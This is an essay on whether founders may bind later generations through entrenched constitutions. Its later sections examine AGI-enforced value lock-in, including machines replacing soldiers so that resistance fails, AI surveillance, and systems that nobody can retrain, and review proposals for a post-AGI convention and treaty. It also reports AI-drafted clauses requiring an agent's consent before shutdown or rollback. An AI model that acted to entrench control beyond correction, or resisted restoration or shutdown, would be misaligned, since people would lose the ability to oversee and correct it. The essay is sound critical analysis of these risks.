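Burke had a better argument than the promise of 1689. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) he describes society as a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born", because no generation can achieve its purposes alone. If each generation started afresh, he thought, people would be little better than summer flies. This is a good reason for the living to be careful with what they inherit, but it does not show that the dead should make the final decision. The unborn are partners too, and a founder who fixes a rule for ever decides for them without consulting them.

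### Ulysses and the mast

Modern defenders of entrenchment mostly argue that limits can make a people freer, rather than appealing to the authority of the dead. Stephen Holmes, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which rule out some sentences but also make it possible to say things. A crowd cannot decide anything until it knows who may vote, when, and how to count the votes. A generation that inherits such rules has more time to govern than one that has to keep reopening them.

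Jon Elster offered a different comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, and a constitution might likewise protect a people from its own later passions. Elster withdrew much of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that constitution-makers usually want to bind other people, such as rival parties or their own successors. He also noted that a society has nobody outside it to hold it to its decision, as the crew held Ulysses to his.

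Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, accepts the comparison with Ulysses tied to the mast within a generation, since people can choose in a calm moment to limit what they do in an angry one. It fails between generations because later generations did not choose the limits. There is also little reason to assume that founders are calmer than their successors. Tremmel cites a count of 120 countries whose constitutions now refer to the environment or sustainable development, 37 of which explicitly mention future generations. Many of these provisions come from recent decades. Such promises are easy to make, but they are some evidence that later generations can look further ahead than the founders did.

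Jeremy Waldron's objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) would apply even if a constitution bound only the people who wrote it. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement, but citizens who disagree about abortion or free speech are mostly using theirs, and they reach different answers in good faith. Waldron imagines a woman who wavers between religious views, then settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Months later she has new doubts and asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he is protecting one of her considered opinions against another. A society that entrenches a disputed view of rights likewise protects that view against the considered opinions of people who held, or later come to hold, a different one.

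In *Freedom and Time* (2001), Jed Rubenfeld argues that a people is free by making commitments and living up to them over time, even when it would rather not. He compares a people to a person, who could not carry through a marriage or a career by doing only what he wanted at each moment. Rubenfeld therefore rejects the assumption, which he thinks Jefferson and many modern democrats share, that self-government means following the will of the people alive now. But it is hard to treat the people of 1787 and those of today as one person. Someone who marries remembers agreeing to it, while no one alive today took part in the founding. The descendants of enslaved Americans are now part of the people, and even their ancestors had no part in the original commitment.

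### A ban on slavery and an unequal senate

A theory of when founders may bind later generations should be able to address two kinds of rule that most people judge very differently. One forbids any return to slavery. The other permanently gives some citizens more representation than others, as the American Senate does by giving every state an equal vote.

Jefferson's argument seems to make both the ban on slavery and the Senate rule expire after 19 years. But he also says that the living are masters of their own persons, and Paine says that "Man has no property in man". On those premises, enslaving people would be wrong even if no earlier generation had forbidden it. (Jefferson himself enslaved hundreds of people.) The ban therefore does not depend on the authority of the founders who wrote it, who only made a wrong harder to commit. The Senate rule has no such independent support. The case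 for obeying it rests mostly on the bargain of 1787, and Jefferson denies that such a bargain can bind later generations.

Holmes can defend the ban because people held as property cannot take part in self-government. His argument gives weaker support to the Senate's rule for allotting seats. A legislature needs some such rule, but it could also function with an equal one, so this need is no reason to make the Senate's rule permanent.

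Elster sees both rules as binding people other than their makers. The victors of the Civil War imposed abolition on the defeated South, and the small states insisted on a rule that favoured them. If a constitution were legitimate only when its makers had bound themselves, both rules would fail that test. Knowing who bound whom helps explain a clause's history, but we cannot use it to decide which of the two rules to keep.

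Waldron's theory has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Holmes's. It gives the clearest objection to the Senate, because Waldron values majority decision for giving each person's opinion equal weight. It handles slavery less well, since a majority could outvote the potential victims. Waldron might reply that a constitutional clause would not stop a country where the majority wanted slavery. He might also point out that his case against judicial power assumes a society that broadly respects rights. The first reply overlooks countries where opinion is closely divided and the delay caused by a clause might save people. The second means that his theory is least useful in societies that don't broadly respect rights, where the danger is greatest.

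Rubenfeld can call abolition a commitment that Americans made through great sacrifice and should keep. He could also call the Senate compromise a commitment, though several large states accepted it only to secure agreement. To treat the two differently, he would need a way to distinguish a people's commitments from concessions that one part of it extracted from another.

### Outcomes and procedures

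A common compromise is to let founders fix how later generations make decisions, but not what they decide. A two-thirds requirement for amendments fits this compromise because later generations can still get whatever they want if enough of them agree, whereas a ban on slavery dictates the outcome.

Founders have often made particular outcomes permanent, usually for reasons other than protecting rights. Tremmel reports the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai's finding that 28 per cent of 735 past and present constitutions contain provisions that nobody may amend. Since the Second World War, fewer than 30 per cent of such provisions have concerned basic rights. More than 100 constitutions protect a republican form of government, while others protect a monarchy. Iran's constitution makes the Islamic character of the state unalterable. Revolutions kill many people, so Tremmel rightly calls it cynical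 to argue, as some do, that such provisions do no harm because a determined generation can always rebel.

These figures are a reason to bind later generations to procedures rather than outcomes, but a procedure can decide outcomes too. Any rule that requires more than a majority favours whatever is already in place. In 1860 the slave states could use the three-quarters requirement in Article V to block abolition. Since 1865 the same requirement has protected abolition, because any thirteen of today's fifty states can block its repeal.

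The advantage is greater when the rule also decides whose votes count. At the 2020 census, the thirteen least populous states had about 4.4 per cent of the fifty states' population, yet together they can block any amendment. A single state can also refuse to give up its equal vote in the Senate. That rule is procedural in form, but the people it disadvantages cannot change it without permission from the people it favours.

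Jefferson saw this problem in 1789. He accepted that a power of repeal might be as good as an expiry date if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment". But he thought no government met that condition, because representation was "unequal and vicious", factions captured public councils, and bribery corrupted them. His remedy of automatic expiry is open to Madison's objections, but his condition is a good test of whether a procedure leaves later generations free.

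A procedure can be fair even if those it disadvantages cannot change it without the consent of those it favours. An entrenched ban on slavery puts would-be slave owners in that position, but they have no right to own people, which is a judgement about the outcome. The eternity clause in Germany's Basic Law rests on a similar judgement, since it protects human dignity along with democracy. Waldron would object that founders who make such judgements permanent will sometimes be wrong, and the amendment that Congress proposed in 1861 to protect slavery for ever is a strong example of this.

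A time limit reduces the damage from mistakes. Portugal generally allows constitutional revision only once every five years, though four-fifths of its parliament can act sooner. Tremmel suggests that a commission should review the constitution about every 25 years, which would give people some peace between reviews while still consulting each generation. Somebody still has to decide who sits on the commission and how it votes. If the American states had equal votes in a periodic convention, the small states could use them to defend their equal votes in the Senate.

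## How AI could enforce a constitution, and what that would change

No founder has been able to enforce a constitution after death, because a constitution only has an effect if living officials, soldiers and voters act on it. Some writers on AI think that machines could take over enforcement and continue it almost indefinitely.

### The mechanism

*AGI and Lock-in* makes the argument at length, and MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought condenses it into four steps.

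1. The founders train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give it the means. The AGI might run the country, or the founders might build every military and police system to obey the constitution, to consult the AGI when the text is unclear, and to stop anyone from building systems that would not obey.
3. They store copies in many places, so that no local disaster or attack destroys them all.
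4. They keep the original unaltered. The working systems have to learn as the world changes, and learning might change their goals, so the original returns from time to time to check them.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them, rather than the Supreme Court, what the Constitution means. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

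Today, founders can leave only writings, which seldom cover what they did not foresee. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an AGI could question founders at length about borderline cases and store enough information about the founders to predict answers they never gave. Keeping many copies would protect this record from random damage, because the chance that most copies are corrupted falls exponentially with their number.

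AI companies already write documents they call constitutions. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called the revised one for Anthropic's model Claude perhaps the best insight yet into how a large company tries to steer such a system. But that document guides one company's model and the company can rewrite it, whereas MacAskill describes a constitution for a whole country or the world, which its makers might be unable to change.

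The first of the mechanism's two conditions is that someone solves alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend. Nobody has yet done so. Finnveden and his co-authors think that lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. The AI need not be smarter than people, its values need only be close to the founders', and it need not keep up with less carefully built rivals, because a dominant power could ban those. Such a power could therefore use slow and expensive checks. A government still in a race could not, so this advantage is available only to someone who has already won.

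The other condition is a single dominant power or a treaty that rivals can verify. Under such a treaty, each country would have to show that all its military and police AI was built to obey the agreement. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Rivals could then make promises they could not later break. A country could also entrench its own constitution this way without a treaty, but the constitution would last only if the country became dominant or kept a share of world power.

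### Four sources of instability

*AGI and Lock-in* names four reasons why states have been unstable in the past. Each has an example among the five foundings.

| Source | What it broke or altered | What AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | France, 1791: war turned the king's veto into a crisis | Nothing by itself; world government or very strong defences would remove it |
| Ageing and death | Japan: most adults of 1947 had died before the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 in 2014 | Removed for the enforcer, since software does not age |
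| Technological and social change | United States: the cotton gin of 1793 made slavery far more profitable | Faster at first; removed only when little is left to invent |
| Internal rebellion | France, August 1792; United States, 1861 | Removed, if machines replace soldiers and police |

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it solves the problem of succession, but that it cannot shield future leaders from the example of freer countries without falling behind them. He therefore saw two great dangers: technology that helps with succession, and movement towards world government. An AGI-enforced world constitution would combine both dangers.

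The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. None of the five foundings collapsed because a leader died of old age. The Japanese example is also uncertain, since China's growing power gave Abe another reason to act.

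The American example shows how technology can undo a bargain that nobody has repealed. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut told the Philadelphia convention that slavery would disappear in time, but the number of enslaved people in the country grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. AGI would probably bring many such surprises in quick succession. Finnveden and his co-authors argue, however, that an already dominant power could survive them, because no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overtake it.

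However, the list covers only how governments fall, and constitutions often end while the government survives, as Zimbabwe's settlement did under Mugabe. An AGI built to obey the constitution would stop a ruler like him, but one built to obey the ruler would protect him from rebellion and leave him free to ignore the constitution.

### Why resistance would stop working

In the coordination game, a group that resists the ruler loses 1, and his victim loses 3 unless both groups resist. Suppose now that joint resistance succeeds only with probability *q*, and that the victim, A, thinks the other group, B, will join in with probability *b*. Giving in costs A 3. Resisting costs it 1 + 3(1 − *bq*) on average, so A resists only if

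*bq* > 1/3

In the original game *q* was 1, and a clear constitution helped by raising *b*. If *q* falls to one half, A gives in unless it is at least two-thirds sure that B will help. If *q* is below one third, A gives in even when it is certain of B's help, so even a perfectly clear constitution makes no difference to what citizens do.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and automation could push *q* that low by removing the need. South Korean soldiers were slow to carry out the martial law order of December 2024, and a general strike defeated the German coup of 1920. Machines built to follow orders would not hesitate, and a strike would have little effect on an economy that did not need workers. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant power could even afford one AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain could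 be rented for about $10 an hour, and the price was likely to fall. According to the paper, much less surveillance would probably be enough, aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction and unauthorised space travel. MacAskill describes a quieter possibility, in which rulers design the next generation, human or digital, to approve of them.

A constitution enforced by an AGI could still give people the vote, and the AGI could enforce election results as strictly as any other rule. But citizens would then have that power only because the AGI enforced it, and they could not take it back by force if the AGI stopped.

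With AI, the chain of enforcers could end at a machine whose goal is to obey the constitution, instead of at people who obey out of self-interest. That works only once nobody can retrain the machine. Until then, the constitution depends on the few people who can retrain it, while everyone else is losing the means to resist them. Afterwards, nobody can correct a mistake in the machine's instructions unless the founders provided a way to do so.

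### The size of the claim

If the risk of a national constitution ending is the same every year, the median lifespan implies a risk of about 3.6 per cent a year. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk *r* of about one in 1.4 million, since (1 − *r*)^1,000,000 must equal 1/2. That is some 50,000 times lower than the historical figure.

Removing most of the causes of failure would not make constitutions last anywhere near a million years. If the four sources of instability contributed equally to the historical risk and AI eliminated three of them, the remaining risk would be 0.9 per cent a year, and half of all constitutions would still end within 77 years. The argument for a million years therefore has to address every cause, including any that nobody has listed.

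Even natural disasters would be too dangerous without some protection. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that one will destroy humanity or permanently ruin civilisation this century. That is about one in a million a year, which exceeds the limit. The paper argues that AI would be less vulnerable, because machines do not catch diseases or depend on crops. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

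The comparison with national constitutions is somewhat unfair, because the statistics count a constitution as ended even when a similar one replaces it, and values can outlive many texts. Past rates would also be a poor guide if AI removed what caused them. But the argument then rests entirely on the mechanism, which nobody has tried. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. For trillions of years, they put the probability of feasibility at 20 per cent or more.

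### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next twenty years, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Under this process, nobody would have to reduce the risk 50,000-fold at the start.

On that schedule, it takes 17 stages to pass a million years. With a 96 per cent chance of success at each stage, the chance of completing all 17 is almost exactly one half. The first stage is not very demanding, since a 4 per cent risk over ten years is about a ninth of the historical rate. But the last stage lasts about 655,000 years, so its yearly risk has to be about one in 16 million. A fixed 4 per cent risk per stage would also end in failure eventually. To have a chance of never failing, a regime would have to reduce the risk from each stage to the next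 as well. If that risk started at 10 per cent and halved every time, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never failing.

The process could begin before the technology for permanent control exists, and MacAskill thinks it could probably begin now. He therefore suggests that the American founders' values may yet last for a very long time, if AI comes to enforce them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls John Adams "prophetic" for writing in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". Adams wrote this before the Philadelphia convention met, in a book defending the state constitutions.

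American history does not look much like an escape so far. The founders' settlement on slavery did not become more secure with each stage, and it ended in war. MacAskill says their liberal values survived "in modified but recognisable form", but the modifications include the end of slavery and votes for women. Whoever wrote the AI's instructions would have to choose which version to preserve, and might deserve more credit than anyone in 1787. The union itself may have been the founders' more contingent contribution. Without a Congress that could tax, the thirteen states might have become several countries, none of them large enough to lead in AI.

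### From feasible to likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about feasibility, though it treats agreement among the actors as a much larger obstacle than cost. MacAskill goes further and, in Forethought's summary, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He expects that even a small lead could then become decisive, and that leaders facing so much upheaval would want to secure their power at least temporarily and would then have few reasons to stop. This is a plausible account of the leaders' motives, but, as Goldstein and Salib object, it does not explain why their rivals would let them get that far.

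If nobody gets that far, competition may decide the outcome. Assadi points to the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hardly anyone would have chosen the result. He thinks that only a world government, strong coordination among states or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent another future that nobody chose. He gives no probabilities, but if each of the three had an even chance of failing, given that any before it had failed, the chance of such a future would be at least one in eight.

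If defending territory were easier than attacking it, several constitutions could last side by side. MacAskill thinks star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. In that case, the rules for dividing up space could matter more than any one country's constitution.

### Hanson's criticisms

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), the economist Robin Hanson disputes that immortality would make values permanent. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Immortal beings could also keep competing without any of them taking over. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI system leaping far ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen. Even then, he expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts the point about aliens, but a billion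 years is long enough for most of what MacAskill fears.

Hanson's more original objection is that large systems rot. As he explains in *Will World Government Rot?*, programmers adapt software to new needs until its parts depend on one another so much that it becomes hard to change, and eventually someone has to rewrite it from scratch. Legal systems also grow tangled, though the emperor Justinian simplified Rome's. Hanson later added a finding by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

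A stored original would not rot this way, because nobody would be adapting it, but it would become outdated. The working systems that did adapt could still become tangled. Rot is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AGI-enforced order would work well for a million years, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall, since a decaying world government would have no competitors to replace it. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits that he had missed the most worrisome scenario, a competent world government with bad values. He also warns that a central power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one.

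### Whether values would drift

AI systems might drift even if nobody tampered with them. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's are too, learning new facts could shift them. The concepts in its instructions might also change meaning. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest resetting the systems often, testing them in simulated crises, and having many copies vote on hard questions.

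Voting among copies of an AI helps only against random errors. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If a shared flaw makes every copy misjudge the same 10 per cent of cases, the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many copies vote.

Resetting raises a different problem, because a restored original has no information about the present. A restored Madison would need a briefing on the internet before ruling on free speech online, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the ruling. The paper proposes briefing several copies differently and letting them argue. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could keep such questions away from its AI systems, or even stop philosophical inquiry that might change their values. The authors hope such restrictions would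 be rare, since they would also prevent the institution from discovering that its founders were wrong.

### If the founders disagree

Madison and Hamilton would soon have given different answers. In February 1791, less than three years after they finished *The Federalist* together, Madison told Congress that it had no power to charter a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded Washington that it did. But in 1816, as president, Madison signed the charter of a second bank. Someone who wanted to preserve his judgement would have to choose between his position in 1791 and his position in 1816.

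Founders could deal with this by storing several interpreters and a rule for counting their votes, or by training a single AGI on answers they had all approved. Both methods would expose disagreements before anyone signed. Past founders often reached agreement by leaving them hidden, as they did in Philadelphia over slavery in the western territories. South Africa's negotiators could agree on "just and equitable" compensation partly because the phrase left the amount to later judges. If they could have asked a reliable machine what it would award for a particular farm, one side would have known it had lost and might have refused to sign. The negotiators could still have told the machine to leave the question to later parliaments, but then the people living at that later time would have decided it, as they do now.

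## Proposals for a post-AGI convention

The most detailed proposals for a post-AGI settlement rely on founders leaving hard questions to the people who come after them. Most of these proposals come from Forethought, and MacAskill wrote or co-wrote many of them. He describes several as unfinished work that he has no current plans to pursue.

People in the AI industry had already thought of a convention. Lepore recounts in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, read Madison's notes on the Philadelphia convention in 2016 because he wanted to bring AI into the world democratically. He said he was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. Nobody set up the board, and by late 2026 no government had committed to a convention of the kind MacAskill describes.

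### One month at the threshold

MacAskill's plan for a convention, which Forethought published in January 2026, has four steps.

1. A panel of leading experts decides when the intelligence explosion has begun. It uses indicators chosen in advance, such as AI benchmarks, investment in AI and economic data.
2. The United States, which has promised this beforehand, pauses frontier AI development for one month.
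3. During that month it hosts a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not try to steal model weights.
4. The delegates draft treaties on AI and on other matters that existing law hardly covers, such as new weapons and resources in space.

The panel should act late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help the delegates think. It also has to act before one country is far ahead, while rivals can still credibly threaten to withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. MacAskill concedes that the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

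The country in the lead might see no reason to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft, interrupted supplies and a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that political leaders may fear an upheaval that could undermine them too. He also thinks leaders act partly on ideology, and that the United States would give up little by sharing, compared with its enormous gains. The reply about threats is the most convincing, but it holds only if the panel acts in time.

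Another objection is that the treaties would be unenforceable, because the United States would soon be strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill answers that it might honor them anyway, or that the treaties could require all further AI development to go through an international collaboration. Such a collaboration would provide a way to enforce the treaties, but would be much harder to agree on within a month.

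The plan also depends on how fast AI improves. If the explosion took only days or weeks, it might be well under way before the delegates arrived. If AI improved slowly, ordinary politics could handle it. MacAskill expects the explosion to take months or a few years, and suggests that governments agree in advance to start the pause as soon as the panel decides. A reader of the note warned that the panel might announce an explosion that is not happening.

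### A constitution for one year

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes a more ambitious version. Viatopia is MacAskill's word for a society that is on track to reach a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Once someone has built aligned human-level AI, the leading country would invite representatives of every country and give them a month to write a constitution for the post-AGI world. If they needed longer, they could adopt a one-year constitution and then renegotiate it, as often as necessary. MacAskill thinks the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on working everything out for themselves.

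The process resembles lock-in escape velocity, except that people use each period to secure more time to think instead of more time in power. A temporary authority could abuse the process to stay in power, as the French Convention did after suspending the constitution of 1793.

Extending the pause would also be harder than getting the first month. MacAskill's argument that the leader can pause and stay ahead assumes a lead of significantly more than a month. A country with a four-month lead could pause alone for about four months before its rivals caught up, so a pause of several years would need their agreement.

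### An interim coalition of democracies

In Forethought's note on how the first AGI project might become a world government, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose that a coalition of democracies run the project under explicitly temporary terms. They think people will design a much better world government with more thought and help from AI.

They leave most countries out partly because the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Finally, they argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone else adds only about one more. Counting this way makes the exclusion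 of several billion people seem minor.

One proposal would fix each country's share of the votes, so that no country could gain power by creating digital citizens. The shares would be unequal, because with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turns these ideas into a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares. The other founding members, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would together have 15 per cent. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent for countries that had agreed to stop training frontier models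 on their own, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members.

The founders' separate consent may be the only real limit on the United States, because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent of shares on sale and every other share carried a vote, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass major decisions by itself. MacAskill includes the founders' consent in his summary but leaves it out of the draft treaty.

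### Bargains before the winner is known

Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance, which you can't buy once your house is on fire.

Suppose that either the United States or China will come to dominate the world. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each country values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. A country with a probability *p* of winning then regards the gamble as worth

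10,000^*p* units for certain

At even odds that is only 100 units, so both countries would much rather have a guaranteed 5,000. The table extends this example to other odds.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
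| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would prefer an even split to the gamble until the stronger side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. Above that, the weaker side can still get a deal, but only for less than half. The calculation assumes they agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there would not be enough for both.

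The paper also considers bargains between individuals, such as an agreement that one person will pay another if AI-assisted research concludes that there are objective moral facts. People could badly regret such deals. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. The paper therefore suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their future claims, and letting a later AI system cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when they were made.

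Readers proposed alternatives in reply to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper. One wanted the two powers to build a single superintelligence together instead of dividing the universe into camps. Another thought that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. A third suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and leaving the terms to wiser successors.

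South Africa's two-stage settlement somewhat resembled the third, since the negotiators agreed on binding principles and left an elected assembly to write the detailed text. The United States and China could likewise agree early on each side's minimum share and postpone most other decisions. But the South African principles stopped applying once the final constitution took effect, whereas a division of space might be permanent.

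### The design compared with earlier foundings

A month is very little time for a constitutional convention. The Philadelphia delegates took nearly four, even though they had the Virginia Plan within days of starting. American officers drafted Japan's constitution in a week, but they did not have to bargain with anyone over it. The French constitution of 1793 took a few weeks and never came into force. MacAskill expects delegates to do much of the drafting in advance. That would help more with the wording than with disputes like the one over the Senate, which took weeks to settle in Philadelphia.

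China would not be a founding member, though MacAskill would encourage it to join. Japan's occupiers also kept rivals out of a founding, but only after defeating and disarming them. South Africa's negotiators could not disarm Viljoen's followers, so they made concessions to bring them in. China is in a much stronger position than Viljoen was. The draft treaty would give countries that stay outside in good standing access to AI, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. In 1790 Congress used a similar threat to bring Rhode Island into the Union, but Rhode Island had no way to build a rival to it.

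MacAskill says little about who would choose the delegates. Lepore describes how the towns of Massachusetts rejected a constitution in 1778, mainly because the legislature had written it, and in 1780 accepted one written by a special convention. None of these plans gives the public a similar power to vote no.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. To stop the American government from seizing it, the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock the full weights. These precautions matter because promises alone may not restrain whoever controls the use of force, as Mugabe showed in Zimbabwe. The switches and divided weights might restrain an American government at first, but the companies doing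 the work would know how to build another system.

The voting rule has a more encouraging precedent. In South Africa, the ANC was 15 seats short of the majority it needed to adopt a constitution, so it had to bargain. If every share carried a vote, the United States would be about 15 percentage points short of the threshold for major decisions. But fixed votes can outlast the reasons for them, as equal votes in the American Senate have. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that their fixed weights might become badly out of proportion to population, which makes it even more important that renegotiation happens.

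### Who would honour the date?

MacAskill compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations in 1945, which he calls a near miss for meaningful global government. He says the Americans wrote almost all of the UN Charter. This understates the influence of the smaller states, which got a promise of review. Finkelstein (1955) explains that many of them resented the special voting position of the five great powers, and that the review clause came out of that resentment.

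The review never took place. The question came up automatically in 1955, when a simple majority of the General Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could have called a conference. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* predicted open opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but noted doubts among western European, Commonwealth and neutral countries about deciding then. An American draft resolution, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, favoured a review in "auspicious international circumstances". Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* says the "San Francisco promise" of a review remains unfulfilled. Even if a conference had met, any of the five permanent members could have blocked its amendments by refusing to ratify them.

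Intelsat's members did renegotiate its founding terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed votes from other members. The allies accepted these terms in return for a promise of new ones. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) scheduled a report by January 1969, a conference within three months of it, and new terms in force, if possible, by January 1970. The conference opened on time, but the new terms, which capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took effect only in February 1973.

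The table sets these promises beside those from two of the foundings and the one in MacAskill's draft.

| Arrangement | What it promised | If nobody agreed on new terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1945 | A vote after ten years on holding a review | Old terms continued | No review conference |
| West Germany, 1949 | Eventual replacement, with no date | Old terms continued | No replacement |
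| Intelsat, 1964 | New terms, if possible by 1970 | Old terms continued | New terms in 1973 |
| South Africa, 1993 | A new constitution within two years | A referendum, then a new election | Adopted one day early |
| Draft AGI treaty | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | Not specified | |

Only South Africa's agreement had a fallback that took the decision away from the people who had failed to agree. Intelsat worked without one because the United States had its own reasons to make concessions. By 1969 it had already made the early decisions it cared about most, especially the type of satellite. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink.

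A dominant party will honour the date for renegotiation if it would lose less by renegotiating than by refusing. If the current terms are worth 60 to it and the new ones would be worth 40, the other members must be able to inflict a loss of more than 20 for refusing. Intelsat's other members could probably have done so by withholding cooperation and later building their own systems. AGI might make the leader stronger every year and reduce the others' power to punish it to almost nothing. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to accept such terms if it expects its dominance to grow.

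The UN and Intelsat also brought together states that kept their own governments and armies. Four of the five foundings instead remade a single country, and the American one joined thirteen states in a permanent union. An Intelsat member could withdraw on three months' notice. A country that left an AGI coalition would lose its vote on how the coalition used AGI, but the coalition could still use AGI against it.

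In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill proposes a reauthorisation clause, which would require a new institution to be renewed after a set period. The dominant party would gain less by stalling, because it couldn't simply keep the old terms. But Madison's objection to Jefferson is much stronger here, since nobody would want the controls on a superintelligence to lapse because diplomats had missed a deadline. A safer clause would keep the controls if the deadline passed, but automatically cut the dominant party's share of the votes, say from 52 per cent to 40. The United States would have to accept this clause before it was strong enough to refuse, and an AI system that both sides trusted might have to enforce it afterwards.

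The March 2026 paper points out that a deadline might lead each side to race to be stronger when the talks begin, and that the first agreement could unravel as a result. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources would be worth, but Antarctica gave no member the means to dominate the others in the meantime.

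### Forty constitutions written by AI

MacAskill's timetable assumes that AI can help delegates deliberate. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) tested something close to this by running 40 constitutional assemblies in April 2026, using six families of language models. In each assembly, a single model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. Half of the assemblies also had a would-be autocrat called the Hegemon. The characters proposed articles, commented on each other's, and argued. The secretary then wrote a constitution for a community of AI agents, and the others voted on it clause by clause.

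The assemblies produced 627 clauses and agreed on many points, including a ban on "digital slavery" that all 40 adopted. The texts were much weaker on how to apply such rules. Of the 86 clauses on shutting down an agent, only 18 specified who could do it, and 27 required due process without naming anyone to provide it. Many assemblies also required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the restored version.

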